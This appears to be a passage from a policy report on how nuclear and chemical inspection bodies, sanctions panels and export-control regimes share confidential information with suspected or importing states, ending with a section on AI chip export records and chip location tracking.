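Iran has a better case about Grossi's public statements. After the attacks of June 2025, he told interviewers that Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was "still there, under the rubble or, in some cases, without rubble". *Iran Protests Grossi's Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*, published by the Iranian news agency IMNA, reports that Iran's mission in Vienna called this an unauthorised disclosure that broke the safeguards agreement and the IAEA's Statute.

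Paragraph 5 of the agreement lets the IAEA give necessary safeguards information to the Board, but not to journalists. If Grossi knew where the uranium was because Iran had declared it, Iran can argue that he should not have discussed the subject at all. But the remarks IMNA quotes contain no coordinates and are too vague to direct an attack. Reporters had also seen more specific information in a leaked IAEA report. According to the Associated Press, the February 2026 report described vehicles near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan used to store enriched material. The IAEA had seen the vehicles in commercial satellite images, though it presumably knew the purpose of the tunnels from earlier inspections.

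Iran has also complained about inspectors who took documents out of the Fordow enrichment plant in 2025. Inspectors should not remove a plant's papers without permission, even by mistake, and a floor plan of a site that the United States bombed would be sensitive. But Iran would need separate evidence to show that papers taken to Vienna were then given to Israel.

In November 2026, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, made the accusation more personal. He told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had become one of Iran's enemies and was "relaying information on to them". *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026), from Cuba's state news agency Prensa Latina, reports that the IAEA did not immediately respond. *İran*, a fuller account from Turkey's state agency Anadolu, reports that Eslami called this an abuse of an international organisation's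 powers. Neither account mentions any evidence.

### How Iran closed its sites

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's vote, and the United States joined the 12-day campaign. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's Supreme Leader. Iran had begun restricting inspections well before either campaign, and the reasons it gave changed over time.

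| Date | What Iran did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol and declaring new plants early | The United States had left the nuclear deal and Europe had not kept its promises |
| Before June 2025 | Withdrew approval from some inspectors from three European states | Those states' "political action" on the Board |
| Late June 2025 | Suspended cooperation by law | The IAEA had not condemned the attacks, and Iran's sites were unsafe |
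| November 2025 | Ended an agreement on cooperation signed in Cairo | A new Board resolution |
| February 2026 | Called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" | Threats and "acts of aggression" |
| November 2026 | Refused to discuss resuming inspections | The US president's threats to attack again |

None of these formal reasons was that the IAEA had spied for Israel. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) gives the grounds for the 2025 law. According to SpaceWar, Iran then admitted inspectors only with the approval of its Supreme National Security Council. A Reuters report in Kayhan Life describes the end of the Cairo agreement as a reaction to that day's Board vote.

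Iranian officials and commentators have separately raised fears of spying. According to The Jerusalem Post in September 2026, Iran has justified its refusal by saying the IAEA would pass classified information to Iran's attackers. In the same month, Kamiar's Euronews article *IAEA says Iran blocking nuclear inspectors as Hormuz threats mount* reported that Iran's foreign ministry attributed the restrictions to the American and Israeli strikes. The two reasons are compatible, since a government that expects more bombing has more to fear from disclosure.

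The newspaper Iran Daily published the most coherent version of the argument in December 2025. It said that if inspectors entered the damaged sites, the IAEA would report to the Board, the Board's members would inform their governments, and military information would reach the enemy. This does not require a spy or a corrupt official, because the United States sits on the Board and Israel is a member of the IAEA, so both can lawfully read the Director General's reports on Iran. If those reports accurately described which centrifuges survived, or where the enriched uranium was, both governments would learn how well their bombs had worked and what was left to hit.

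In September 2026, Iran, Russia and China made a related argument, that conditions were too dangerous for inspectors. Grossi rejected it, pointing out that inspectors had kept working in Ukraine throughout a longer war. His comparison answers the safety concern well, but it doesn't address what attackers could learn from inspectors' reports.

### Grievance and pretext

Iran's concern about disclosure is older than the war. It first complained of leaks in 2005, and in 2021 it told the IAEA that leaks and unauthorised access had been a "critical challenge" to cooperation for two decades. If the Wall Street Journal's account is right, Iranian officials were themselves reading the IAEA's confidential papers in 2005, which was hypocritical but does not make Iran's complaint false.

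In its 2025 reply, Iran also complained that the IAEA had told the Board about uranium cylinders at Varamin, and about particles of the same type at two locations, without first raising them with Iran. The IAEA had promised in 2014 to approach a state before taking allegations further. A footnote in the IAEA's report apparently stated that the agency had informed Iran about the particles, but Iran denied this. Albright and colleagues list several of the report's assessments as new, but this shows only that the IAEA had not published them before.

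Soldier of the Pen (2025), a blog whose writer describes a long career in IAEA safeguards, gives a more detached view. The writer thought it was credible to find that Iran had not cooperated constructively, because it had chosen when to cooperate. But the writer also thought Iran might have a point that Grossi had exceeded his mandate by publicly expressing concern about its highly enriched uranium.

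The evidence of pretext is mainly about timing. Iran's biggest reductions in access before the war followed the collapse of the nuclear deal, and Iran did not blame Israeli spying at the time. It published its documents about Grossi on the day of a vote it had strong reason to discredit. The Jerusalem Post also notes that in 2021, when there was no war, Iran kept inspectors out of a workshop at Karaj although Grossi believed he had an agreement on access.

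Iran's behaviour since the attacks could be explained by fear of another attack or by an attempt to hide material. It has barred inspectors from the bombed sites, where they could learn most about its remaining capabilities, but admitted them to the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel. According to the IAEA report that the Associated Press saw, by February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into each undamaged site at least once, except a power plant under construction at Karun. The AP's November story describes Bushehr as the only site inspected since June 2025. The accounts conflict on the undamaged sites, but they agree that inspectors have not returned to the bombed ones.

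The attacks best explain the near-total loss of access, and the political quarrel at the Board made it worse. Distrust over information probably made Iran less willing to return to inspections, but there is no sign in the record that it was the main cause. Iran would very likely have shut the bombed sites even if no IAEA report had leaked.

On 9 September 2026, the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), this was the first such referral in 20 years, and the Board acted because Iran had failed to cooperate over the uranium traces. By November, the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% for 17 months, although its guidelines call for monthly checks.

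The IAEA also did not know the exact location of the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a tunnel network that the attackers had targeted.

Iran raised confidentiality again in a letter that the IAEA described that month. The United States had offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran asked the agency to ensure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" the information it held. The request was sensible because a reward of that size could tempt current or former inspectors, and the IAEA has few sanctions against staff who have left.

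The same report urged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return, which could help show whether Iran's grievance is genuine or a pretext. For example, Iran could let inspectors verify the quantity of enriched uranium while the Secretariat kept the location out of its reports to the Board. If Iran refused even that, its refusal would be harder to explain by a fear that Board members would learn where to strike. Iran could still fear a thief or an informer inside the Secretariat, and the IAEA's own finding about the stolen papers makes that fear harder to dismiss.

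## How have other bodies shared secrets with importing or suspected states?

Other control bodies have faced the same problem as the IAEA and have made different choices about what to share. The chemical weapons organisation shares each member's declarations with the others. The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran a vote on its own sensitive purchases. Iraq had no seat on the UN commission that inspected it in the 1990s, but the commission's work still served American intelligence.

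### Chemical declarations for every member

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its 193 members include almost every state that makes or imports industrial chemicals. They also include Syria, whose former government used chemical weapons, according to OPCW investigators, and Russia, which Western governments accuse of using them. All members sit in the Conference of the States Parties, and 41 have seats on the Executive Council. Russia lost its Council seat in the 2023 election but stayed in the OPCW.

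The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the Secretariat to routinely give member states the data they need to be sure that others are complying, including every state's initial and annual declarations and general reports on the results of verification. The IAEA's standard agreement instead keeps information secret by default, with an exception for the Board.

The declarations also cover trade. Governments report national totals for certain chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, including how much they exported to or imported from each partner country. The two countries' figures often differ, usually for mundane reasons such as different customs codes, and the Secretariat asks both governments to explain. An importing state can therefore see what its suppliers declared about their trade with it, which it could not do if only the suppliers held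 the figures.

The OPCW (2017) sorts confidential information into three levels according to how much harm disclosure would do.

| Level | Harm from disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some prejudice to the Convention, a state or a firm | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, inspection goals for a plant, unpublished production methods |
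| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis, site plans, a list of customers and the quantity each bought |

Under the OPCW's system, a state chooses the confidentiality level for its own declaration, and the same kind of declaration can fall under any of the three levels. The level governs only how carefully people must handle a document, not who receives it. A government that marks its whole declaration Highly Protected still cannot keep it from members entitled to see it, and it may not use the label to hide a violation. In 2021, Iran asked the IAEA to mark every report on the country "confidential". Under the OPCW's rules, that would have changed how people handled the reports but not who received them.

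Much of the most sensitive material never reaches the OPCW in The Hague. Process diagrams, photographs and customer lists can stay locked up at the plant for inspectors to consult during visits. The inspection report must contain only facts relevant to compliance. If necessary, the Secretariat rewrites it in a less sensitive form before sending it to anyone except the inspected state. Staff must store information, as far as they can, in a form that does not identify the plant. A state gets 30 days' notice before the Secretariat clears an employee to read confidential material about it.

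In 2008 the OPCW instructed delegations to collect confidential papers by hand (OPCW, 2008). They made an appointment at headquarters, where two staff checked the visitor's identity card before handing over the document. Each member state got one copy of any paper going to a meeting of the Council or the Conference, and staff were not allowed to make more. That would put fewer than 200 copies in circulation, compared with the more than 1,000 accounts that Iran counted on the IAEA's GovAtom website. The method makes bulk theft harder, but it is inconvenient for small delegations and doesn't stop a diplomat from photocopying the paper back at the mission.

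The OPCW also asks more of its member governments than the IAEA does. They must give its papers at least the protection they give to comparable national secrets and explain on request how they handle the papers. The Director-General may ask every member for regular reports on this. But the annex provides punishments only for staff, and governments need only cooperate with an investigation "to the extent possible".

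These rules could not stop a member from trying to steal information it was not entitled to see. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers in The Hague with a car full of antennas, parked at a hotel next to the OPCW, and expelled them. The Dutch government said they had been trying to break into the organisation's wireless network. The OPCW was then working on the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and on an alleged chemical attack by Russia's ally Syria. Russia was on the Executive Council at the time, but its seat had not given it the laboratory and investigation files, so it had a reason to try to steal them.

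### A dispute commission without a dispute

The Convention also created a body much like the confidentiality commission that Iran asked the IAEA to consider in 2021. The Conference appoints the 20 members of the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission for two-year terms from candidates nominated by governments. Members serve as individuals, for no more than three consecutive terms. According to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the Commission can hear a dispute between a member state and the organisation. It can also hear cases that the Conference refers to it or that two states agree to bring.

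Suspected states take a full part in it. Its members for 2025–27 include nationals of Iran, Russia, China and Cuba, as well as Britain, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In 2017 the members elected Iran's ambassador, Alireza Jahangiri, as chair, according to an OPCW announcement at the time.

There is no public sign that the Commission has ever decided a case. The OPCW (2016) stated that nobody had called on the Commission since its creation in 1997. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* lists the Commission's documents up to late 2022, including rules of procedure and early meeting reports but no ruling. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024), the OPCW's deputy head, told members that they would practise conciliation and arbitration on an invented case with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which acts as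 the Commission's registry.

Trust in the system is only one possible explanation for the quiet record. A state that complains must name an opponent, and it is rarely clear who is responsible for a leak. The Commission can hear a dispute between two states only if both agree, and a government accused of leaking has little reason to do so. It is also unclear what a state would gain by winning, since the annex exempts the organisation from liability for breaches by its staff. Iran's proposal for the IAEA would face the same difficulties. Such a commission is inexpensive and probably more useful for reassuring nervous members than for catching leakers.

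### The Douma papers

The OPCW's most damaging known leak came through its own inspectors. On 7 April 2018 an alleged chlorine attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. The organisation's fact-finding team reported on 1 March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon. Two months later a website run by British academics who doubted the official account published an internal paper. Its writer thought the two gas cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Only the Syrian government and its allies had aircraft, so placement by hand would suggest that the scene was staged.

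Outside investigators interviewed 29 people for the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). They found that the writer, whom the report calls Inspector A, had played a minor part in the inquiry. In 2018 he asked university professors to help him assess the cylinders, against his team leader's instructions, and misled them into thinking the OPCW had engaged them. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but forensic analysis found Highly Protected documents and images on it. He also wrote to them from a private email account and showed his paper to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

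A second inspector left the organisation in August 2018 but kept discussing Highly Protected material with staff. The investigators concluded that both men had deliberately broken their duty of confidentiality. They did not find enough evidence to say who gave the paper to the website, because both men refused to cooperate and Inspector A would not name everyone he had shown it to.

The OPCW was investigating its own critics, so its description of their motives deserves some caution. Its account of the USB drive is more reliable because the investigators could examine the drive. Supporters of the two inspectors regard them as whistleblowers whose doubts the management had ignored. The OPCW answered that most of the analysis took place after Inspector A had stopped supporting the team, and that he had therefore not seen the witness interviews, laboratory results or outside engineers' assessments.

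Russia, which had denied the attack from the start, used the paper against the OPCW at the UN. It had a seat on the Council, but it gained more from two disaffected employees than from anything a governor could lawfully have read. The OPCW responded with compulsory training, yearly signed undertakings from staff and a comparison of its rules with those of six other organisations. Need-to-know had failed because the inspector knew enough to write a plausible paper but didn't know what his colleagues had found since.

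### Iran's vote on its own purchases

Iran had a more direct role in the procurement channel, which the 2015 nuclear deal set up to let Iran lawfully buy sensitive equipment. The deal's *Annex IV*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), created a Procurement Working Group under the Joint Commission. Its participants were Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. An EU official coordinated the group but took no part in decisions on exports.

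A government that wanted to allow an export to Iran sent a proposal to the UN Security Council, which passed it to the coordinator. The coordinator had one working day to forward it to the participants, who had 20 working days to approve or reject it, or 30 if one of them asked for more time. If nobody objected by then, the group recommended approval. One objection stopped a proposal unless two participants asked the full Joint Commission to review it and every member agreed to recommend it. The Security Council then made the final decision.

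Iran received the same proposal as everyone else. The documents that the Joint Commission (2016) adopted show how much it contained:

- a description of the item;
- the names and contact details of the exporter and the importer;
- the purpose and the place where the buyer would use the item;
- a certificate of use signed by an Iranian authority;
- the export licence number, contract date and transport details, at the latest before shipment.

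The application form also had space for the quantity, the total value and technical documents.

Iran already knew most of this information, because an Iranian company had negotiated the purchase and an Iranian ministry or the country's atomic energy organisation had signed the certificate. The group showed Iran only proposals for sales to Iran. Iran had no reason to see what the same German toolmaker was selling to Turkey.

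The other governments' votes were more revealing. The coordinator forwarded each approval and rejection to all participants, so Iran could see who had objected. If American officials kept rejecting exports to one company, Iran could guess that they suspected it. But an objecting government had only to give relevant information "as appropriate", taking account of the need to protect secrets. That government could reject a machine because of an intercepted message without mentioning the message, so Iran could challenge the refusal but not the evidence behind it.

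The commercial risk came mostly from the other participating governments, both importers and exporters. A German firm's offer went to China, France and the United States, all of which have firms that make industrial equipment. The participants therefore adopted a confidentiality statement, promising to prevent unauthorised disclosure, respect proprietary rights and not take commercial advantage of the information they received. The coordinator marked each transmission "PWG in Confidence". The statement contains no penalty for a government that breaks its promise and no procedure for a firm that thinks it has lost business.

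The group reported to the Security Council every six months, and the published figures show that it had little work. Two states submitted five proposals in the second half of 2016 (UN Security Council, 2016), and three states submitted ten in the next half-year (UN Security Council, 2017). There were 13 between December 2017 and June 2018 (UN Security Council, 2018). The UN Security Council listed five, all from one state, in what appears to be the following period, and the UN Security Council (2020) listed three.

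Together, these five reports list 36 proposals. They record 22 recommendations for approval, six withdrawals and one recommendation to disapprove. The full total is higher because the reports omit several half-years. The single recommendation to disapprove may understate how often proposals met objections, since a government that heard of an objection in advance could withdraw its proposal to avoid a formal refusal.

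The official reports omitted firms' names and gave little more than totals, but some details still leaked. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* reported that about two-thirds of the first 16 proposals came from Germany. They included machine tools, frequency changers, capacitors, carbon fibre and a pump. The institute's source was probably an official with access. A competitor would have learned little from the disclosure, because it described types of goods and not offers from particular firms.

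The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which deterred most of the companies that might have used the channel. The group went on meeting without the Americans. By May 2025 it had held 99 meetings and had no proposals to review, according to the report attached to Sekeris's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025). The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) records no new proposals in the second half of that year either. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of the old UN sanctions. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as invalid and said the resolution that established the channel had expired on 18 October.

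No public evidence shows that the channel collapsed because Iran misused what it read. The channel is weaker evidence on diversion, because states brought to the group the sales they wanted to make openly, while Iran's covert purchases, if any, stayed outside it. A participant could complain to the Joint Commission about a suspicious purchase, but would then have had to decide how much of its diversion intelligence to show a body that included Iran.

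### Inspectors in Iraq and foreign intelligence

The UN inspectors in Iraq depended far more on national intelligence. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had no seat on the commission. The 21 commissioners, each from a different state, mainly advised, while the executive chairman ran the inspections and reported to the Council. Governments lent most of the inspectors and continued to pay them.

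UNSCOM needed outside help because Iraq was hiding material from its inspectors. The United States flew U-2 spy planes for it, and Israel helped interpret some of the photographs. From the mid-1990s, inspectors also listened to the radio traffic of Iraqi security units they believed were moving documents and equipment ahead of inspections. This was a reasonable way to investigate concealment, but the same units protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were also useful to anyone who wanted to kill or overthrow him.

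In early 1999, *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, without telling UNSCOM. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned in August 1998, said that the United States had taken over the listening operation and no longer gave UNSCOM all the results. Richard Butler, the executive chairman, denied that he had let any government use UNSCOM for spying.

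By then the inspections were over, and no inspector returned until November 2002. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, and their targets included security organisations that inspectors had been studying. Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying, often as an excuse for blocking it, and the reports showed that the accusation was partly true.

In March 1999, a panel under Brazil's UN ambassador, Celso Amorim, recommended that intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors, although the two sides could still talk to clarify a tip. That December, the Security Council set up UNMOVIC to succeed UNSCOM. Its inspectors were UN employees, not officials on loan from governments, and its chairman was Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA. Blix applied the one-way rule, so inspectors reported their findings to the Security Council and not to the intelligence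 service that had supplied the tip.

The rule kept UNMOVIC free of a scandal like UNSCOM's, though its inspections lasted less than four months. It also denied intelligence services the kind of feedback that Rauf and Kelley, writing about Iran, warned the IAEA against giving. Blix later said that inspectors found something at only three of the sites that intelligence had suggested, and that none of the finds was a weapon of mass destruction. The Security Council learned of this result in general terms, but the United States still invaded Iraq.

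One-way flow also did not ensure that inspectors received all the relevant intelligence. In 2004 the CIA acknowledged that it had not told them about 21 of the 105 sites it had considered most suspect. Better protection may well bring in more intelligence on average, as Carnegie and Carson find, but the United States was also preparing for war, and some of its officials did not want the inspections to succeed.

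### North Korea and the panel that Russia ended

North Korea has never had a seat on the bodies that monitor the sanctions against it, but China and Russia, which are friendly to it, have. The Security Council created a sanctions committee in 2006 and added a panel of experts in 2009. The panel eventually had eight members, including one each from the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China, Japan and South Korea. They investigated smuggling and procurement using information from governments, shipping records and their own visits. They reported to the committee, which included all 15 Council members and decided by consensus.

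Every member of the committee therefore read the full report, and any one of them could stop its publication. China blocked the release of the panel's 2011 report, which reached the press anyway. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the experts to remove findings about Russian violations, and then held up the altered version. Reporters regularly obtained the reports before publication. These leaks usually did limited harm, because the committee meant to publish most of the reports within weeks, including the names of the ships and companies involved. A leak could give a suspect a little extra time to rename a vessel or empty a bank account.

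When Russian and Chinese experts put their names to a report by the UN panel on North Korea, other governments could not easily dismiss it as American propaganda. This arrangement became harder to sustain once Russia was itself obtaining North Korean shells and missiles and using them in Ukraine, which the panel was investigating. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, while thirteen Security Council members voted in favour and China abstained. Before the mandate ended on 30 April, three of the experts inspected missile debris in Kharkiv and reported to the sanctions committee that it came from a North Korean ballistic missile.

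In October 2024 eleven governments announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. They were the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, and its second, that October, covered cybertheft and North Korean IT workers abroad.

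The team can exchange intelligence with less fear that it will reach Pyongyang, and no outsider can veto its reports. But it has no UN mandate, so it cannot ask other states for information on the Security Council's authority. Its members include none of the port states in Africa and South-East Asia through which some of the trade has passed, and Russia dismisses it as illegitimate. The change has not clearly reduced the information available to the public, but it has been a loss for any government that distrusts Washington, because nobody that government trusts has seen the evidence.

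### Export notices with Russia in the room

The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, coordinates controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. Its 42 members include the United States, most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, India, Turkey, Ukraine and Russia, but not China. Each government decides its own exports, and a small secretariat in Vienna supports meetings and information exchange. Changes to the common control lists require consensus.

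Members notify each other of certain exports and refusals involving states outside the group. For most dual-use goods, they report refused licences as totals twice a year. For more sensitive goods, they report each refusal within 60 days and are advised to include the buyer's name and the reason. If a member approves a sale that another refused within the past three years, it should tell the others. Members treat all this information as confidential diplomatic correspondence.

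Suppliers notify each other of refused sales to stop a buyer turned down by one from going to another. This requires every supplier to learn the buyer's name, and since 2022 one of those suppliers, Russia, has been the destination the others most want to block. If Germany refused to sell electronics to a trading company in the Gulf because it suspected the goods would go on to a Russian weapons factory, Russia would learn from a full notice that its middleman was under suspicion, and roughly why.

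Russia stayed a member after its invasion of Ukraine because the Arrangement has no practical way to expel a state without consensus. The exchange is secret, so outsiders can't tell how much other members now leave out of their notices. Those members are unlikely to still send Russia the names of suspected Russian front companies. They have also created other channels. The governments that imposed export controls on Russia in 2022 formed a coalition of more than 30 states, and several of them agreed on a common list of the goods that Russia's arms industry most needs. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand set up a group to share information on enforcement.

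Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could agree on few additions to its common control lists while Russia could object. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and others put similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment into their national laws without a Wassenaar decision. In 2025 the European Union added items to its own list that Russia's objections had kept off the common one.

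The chemical field had a comparable arrangement long before the OPCW existed. About 40 supplier states coordinate their chemical and biological export controls through the Australia Group, which began in 1985. They also tell each other about the sales they refuse. Russia, China and Iran are not members. Iran and several other developing countries have long objected that the group discriminates against them, since they accepted the Convention partly in return for open trade in chemicals. All OPCW members see declarations, but some also exchange warnings about buyers through the Australia Group.

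### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, also in Vienna, has gone furthest in sharing. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not taken effect, because some states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. But a preparatory organisation has built most of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories, which detect ground tremors, sounds in the sea and the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

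Any of the more than 180 signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can receive the raw monitoring data and the bulletins that staff make from them. An importer of nuclear technology gets the same seismic record as the United States. Governments, rather than the staff, decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion, so the Secretariat avoids accusations of choosing whom to blame. When North Korea tested weapons between 2006 and 2017, members could compare the official analyses with their own.

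Open sharing works here partly because seismic records expose no informants to arrest and contain little commercial information, and because the locations of nearly all the stations are public. Members with better resources still have an advantage. The United States, for example, also has its own satellites and sensors and need not share what they find.

However, the system depends on states to keep their stations running. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site on the White Sea killed several people and released radiation. Within days, at least four Russian stations that measure airborne radioactivity had stopped sending data. Russian officials said that transmission was voluntary, which was a reasonable argument because the treaty was not in force. Russia kept the measurements to itself, but every member could see when the stations had stopped transmitting, and this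 made Russia look as though it had something to hide.

### What stayed shared and what moved

Membership explains only part of this record. Russia belonged to the OPCW, the North Korea committee, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the test-ban organisation at the same time, and the outcome differed in each.

| Body | What mixed members went on seeing | What went to a smaller group or stayed with its owner |
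|---|---|---|
| OPCW | National declarations, general verification results | Plant documents, warnings about buyers |
| Iran procurement channel | Full proposals for exports to Iran | Intelligence behind objections |
| UNSCOM and UNMOVIC | Reports to the Security Council | U-2 pictures, intercepts, suppliers' identities |
| North Korea panel | Full reports until 2024 | Evidence and analysis now with eleven states |
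| Wassenaar Arrangement | The formal exchange of notices | Probably the names of Russian front companies, and new control lists |
| Test-ban organisation | Raw station data and bulletins | Governments' own satellite and sensor data |

Information was safest to share when the suspected state had supplied it or already knew it. Iran lost and gained almost nothing by reading an application that its own ministry had signed. Governments that submit declarations to the OPCW also have a reason to protect each other's figures, because publishing a rival's would put their own at risk. Instrument data could also be shared safely if the instrument's location and capabilities were not secret. American spy planes did not meet that condition, and their pictures went to Vienna and New York only with American permission.

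Intelligence about diversion was either moved out of these bodies or never shared with them. It names people who do not yet know they are under suspicion, and it loses value as soon as they find out. Confidentiality wording does not solve this if a suspect's government has a legal right to read the notice. The procurement channel came closest to a workable compromise, because it let a government object without giving its evidence. But the channel dealt with goods that had not yet left the exporter, so a refusal was enough. A body that has to accuse a state of diverting goods the state already owns must eventually present some evidence.

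Members' power to block decisions has mattered as much as their access to information. Russia ended the North Korea panel with a veto, and the consensus rule let it hold up changes to the Wassenaar lists. It could not block the OPCW's declarations or the test-ban data in the same way, because members receive these under standing rules without an annual vote. A member could withhold its own contribution, as Russia did in 2019, but could not stop other members' contributions from being shared.

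Moving sensitive work to a smaller group especially disadvantages importing states. Few of them belong to the Australia Group or the North Korea monitoring team, and hardly any have intelligence services that could produce the same evidence alone. They receive the published conclusion, often with a request to act on it, such as by searching a ship or refusing a customer. Those that distrust the group have no colleague inside it who can tell them in confidence whether the evidence was sound.

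## What information do chip export controls produce, and who can see it now?

No international body inspects AI chips or keeps a register of them. National governments, above all the US Commerce Department, hold records, as do the firms that design, make and sell the chips. Buyers in importing states supply many of these records, but the governments of those states mostly see only what the governments themselves collect.

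Since 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. Other companies build them into servers, which may pass through a distributor and a reseller before reaching a user.

| Record | Who holds it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications and decisions | BIS and the applicant | Good on what the seller declared, poor on what happened later |
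| End-user checks | BIS, or the seller that made the check | Depends heavily on surprise |
| Diversion intelligence and customs seizures | Police, customs and intelligence services | Often strong on a single case, but covers few cases |
| Location reports from chips | Some data-centre operators | Little tested at scale |
| Allocation data | Nvidia, server makers, distributors | Good as far as the first buyer |
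| Capacity data | Chipmakers, packaging firms, equipment makers | Good inside the firm, mostly estimates outside it |

### Licences, visits and seizures

A licence application names the buyer, the goods, the quantity and the intended use. It reliably records what the seller told the government, but a smuggler can invent a buyer. Many sales also produced no application. Until 19 November 2026, exporters generally needed no licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore, so a shipment diverted from there might never have appeared in the licensing files. Licensing can also be slow, and CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) points to staff shortages at BIS.

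BIS also sends officials to check whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. The officials normally need the host government's agreement, so an importing state may learn which of its companies are under suspicion. A buyer with advance warning can easily deceive the inspectors. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025 described an investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found that smugglers expecting an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached the copies to other servers.

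Sellers also vet buyers themselves, which sometimes works. In spring 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with trying to ship servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia said the would-be smugglers had failed its vetting and received no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, but if it is true, the company holds a list of rejected buyers that would interest other sellers, much like the export refusals that Wassenaar members report to each other.

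The most sensitive records concern diversion in progress. US authorities secretly put location trackers in some shipments they thought smugglers were likely to divert, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Smugglers who obtained a list of the tracked shipments would know which ones to search and could remove the trackers.

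Other evidence is public. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies illicit trade, searched Chinese government procurement records and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought in about six months. It also used trade data to find 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These numbers are small, but C4ADS could count only chips named in documents, and a careful smuggler would not name them.

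### What a chip could report about itself

For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who with two colleagues had compared five ways of locating exported chips: physical inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. They wanted a method that was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one kind of geolocation, which times signals to and from the chip, met all four conditions.

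In that method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance in km ≤ 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but not in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because network congestion also causes delays. An unplugged chip cannot reply at all. Regulators would therefore get a list of chips to investigate, including some that had not been moved illegally.

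The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. But Feldgoise said that timing had serious limitations and that inspections were a useful supplement.

A single location report contains little more than a chip's identity, a time and a distance, and nothing about what the chip is computing. A complete set of these reports would be far more sensitive, because it would show where each company, university or defence ministry kept its computers.

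Nobody collects such reports nationally yet. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several sites. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further by requiring exported chips to carry a security mechanism. Its sponsors believed the technology existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

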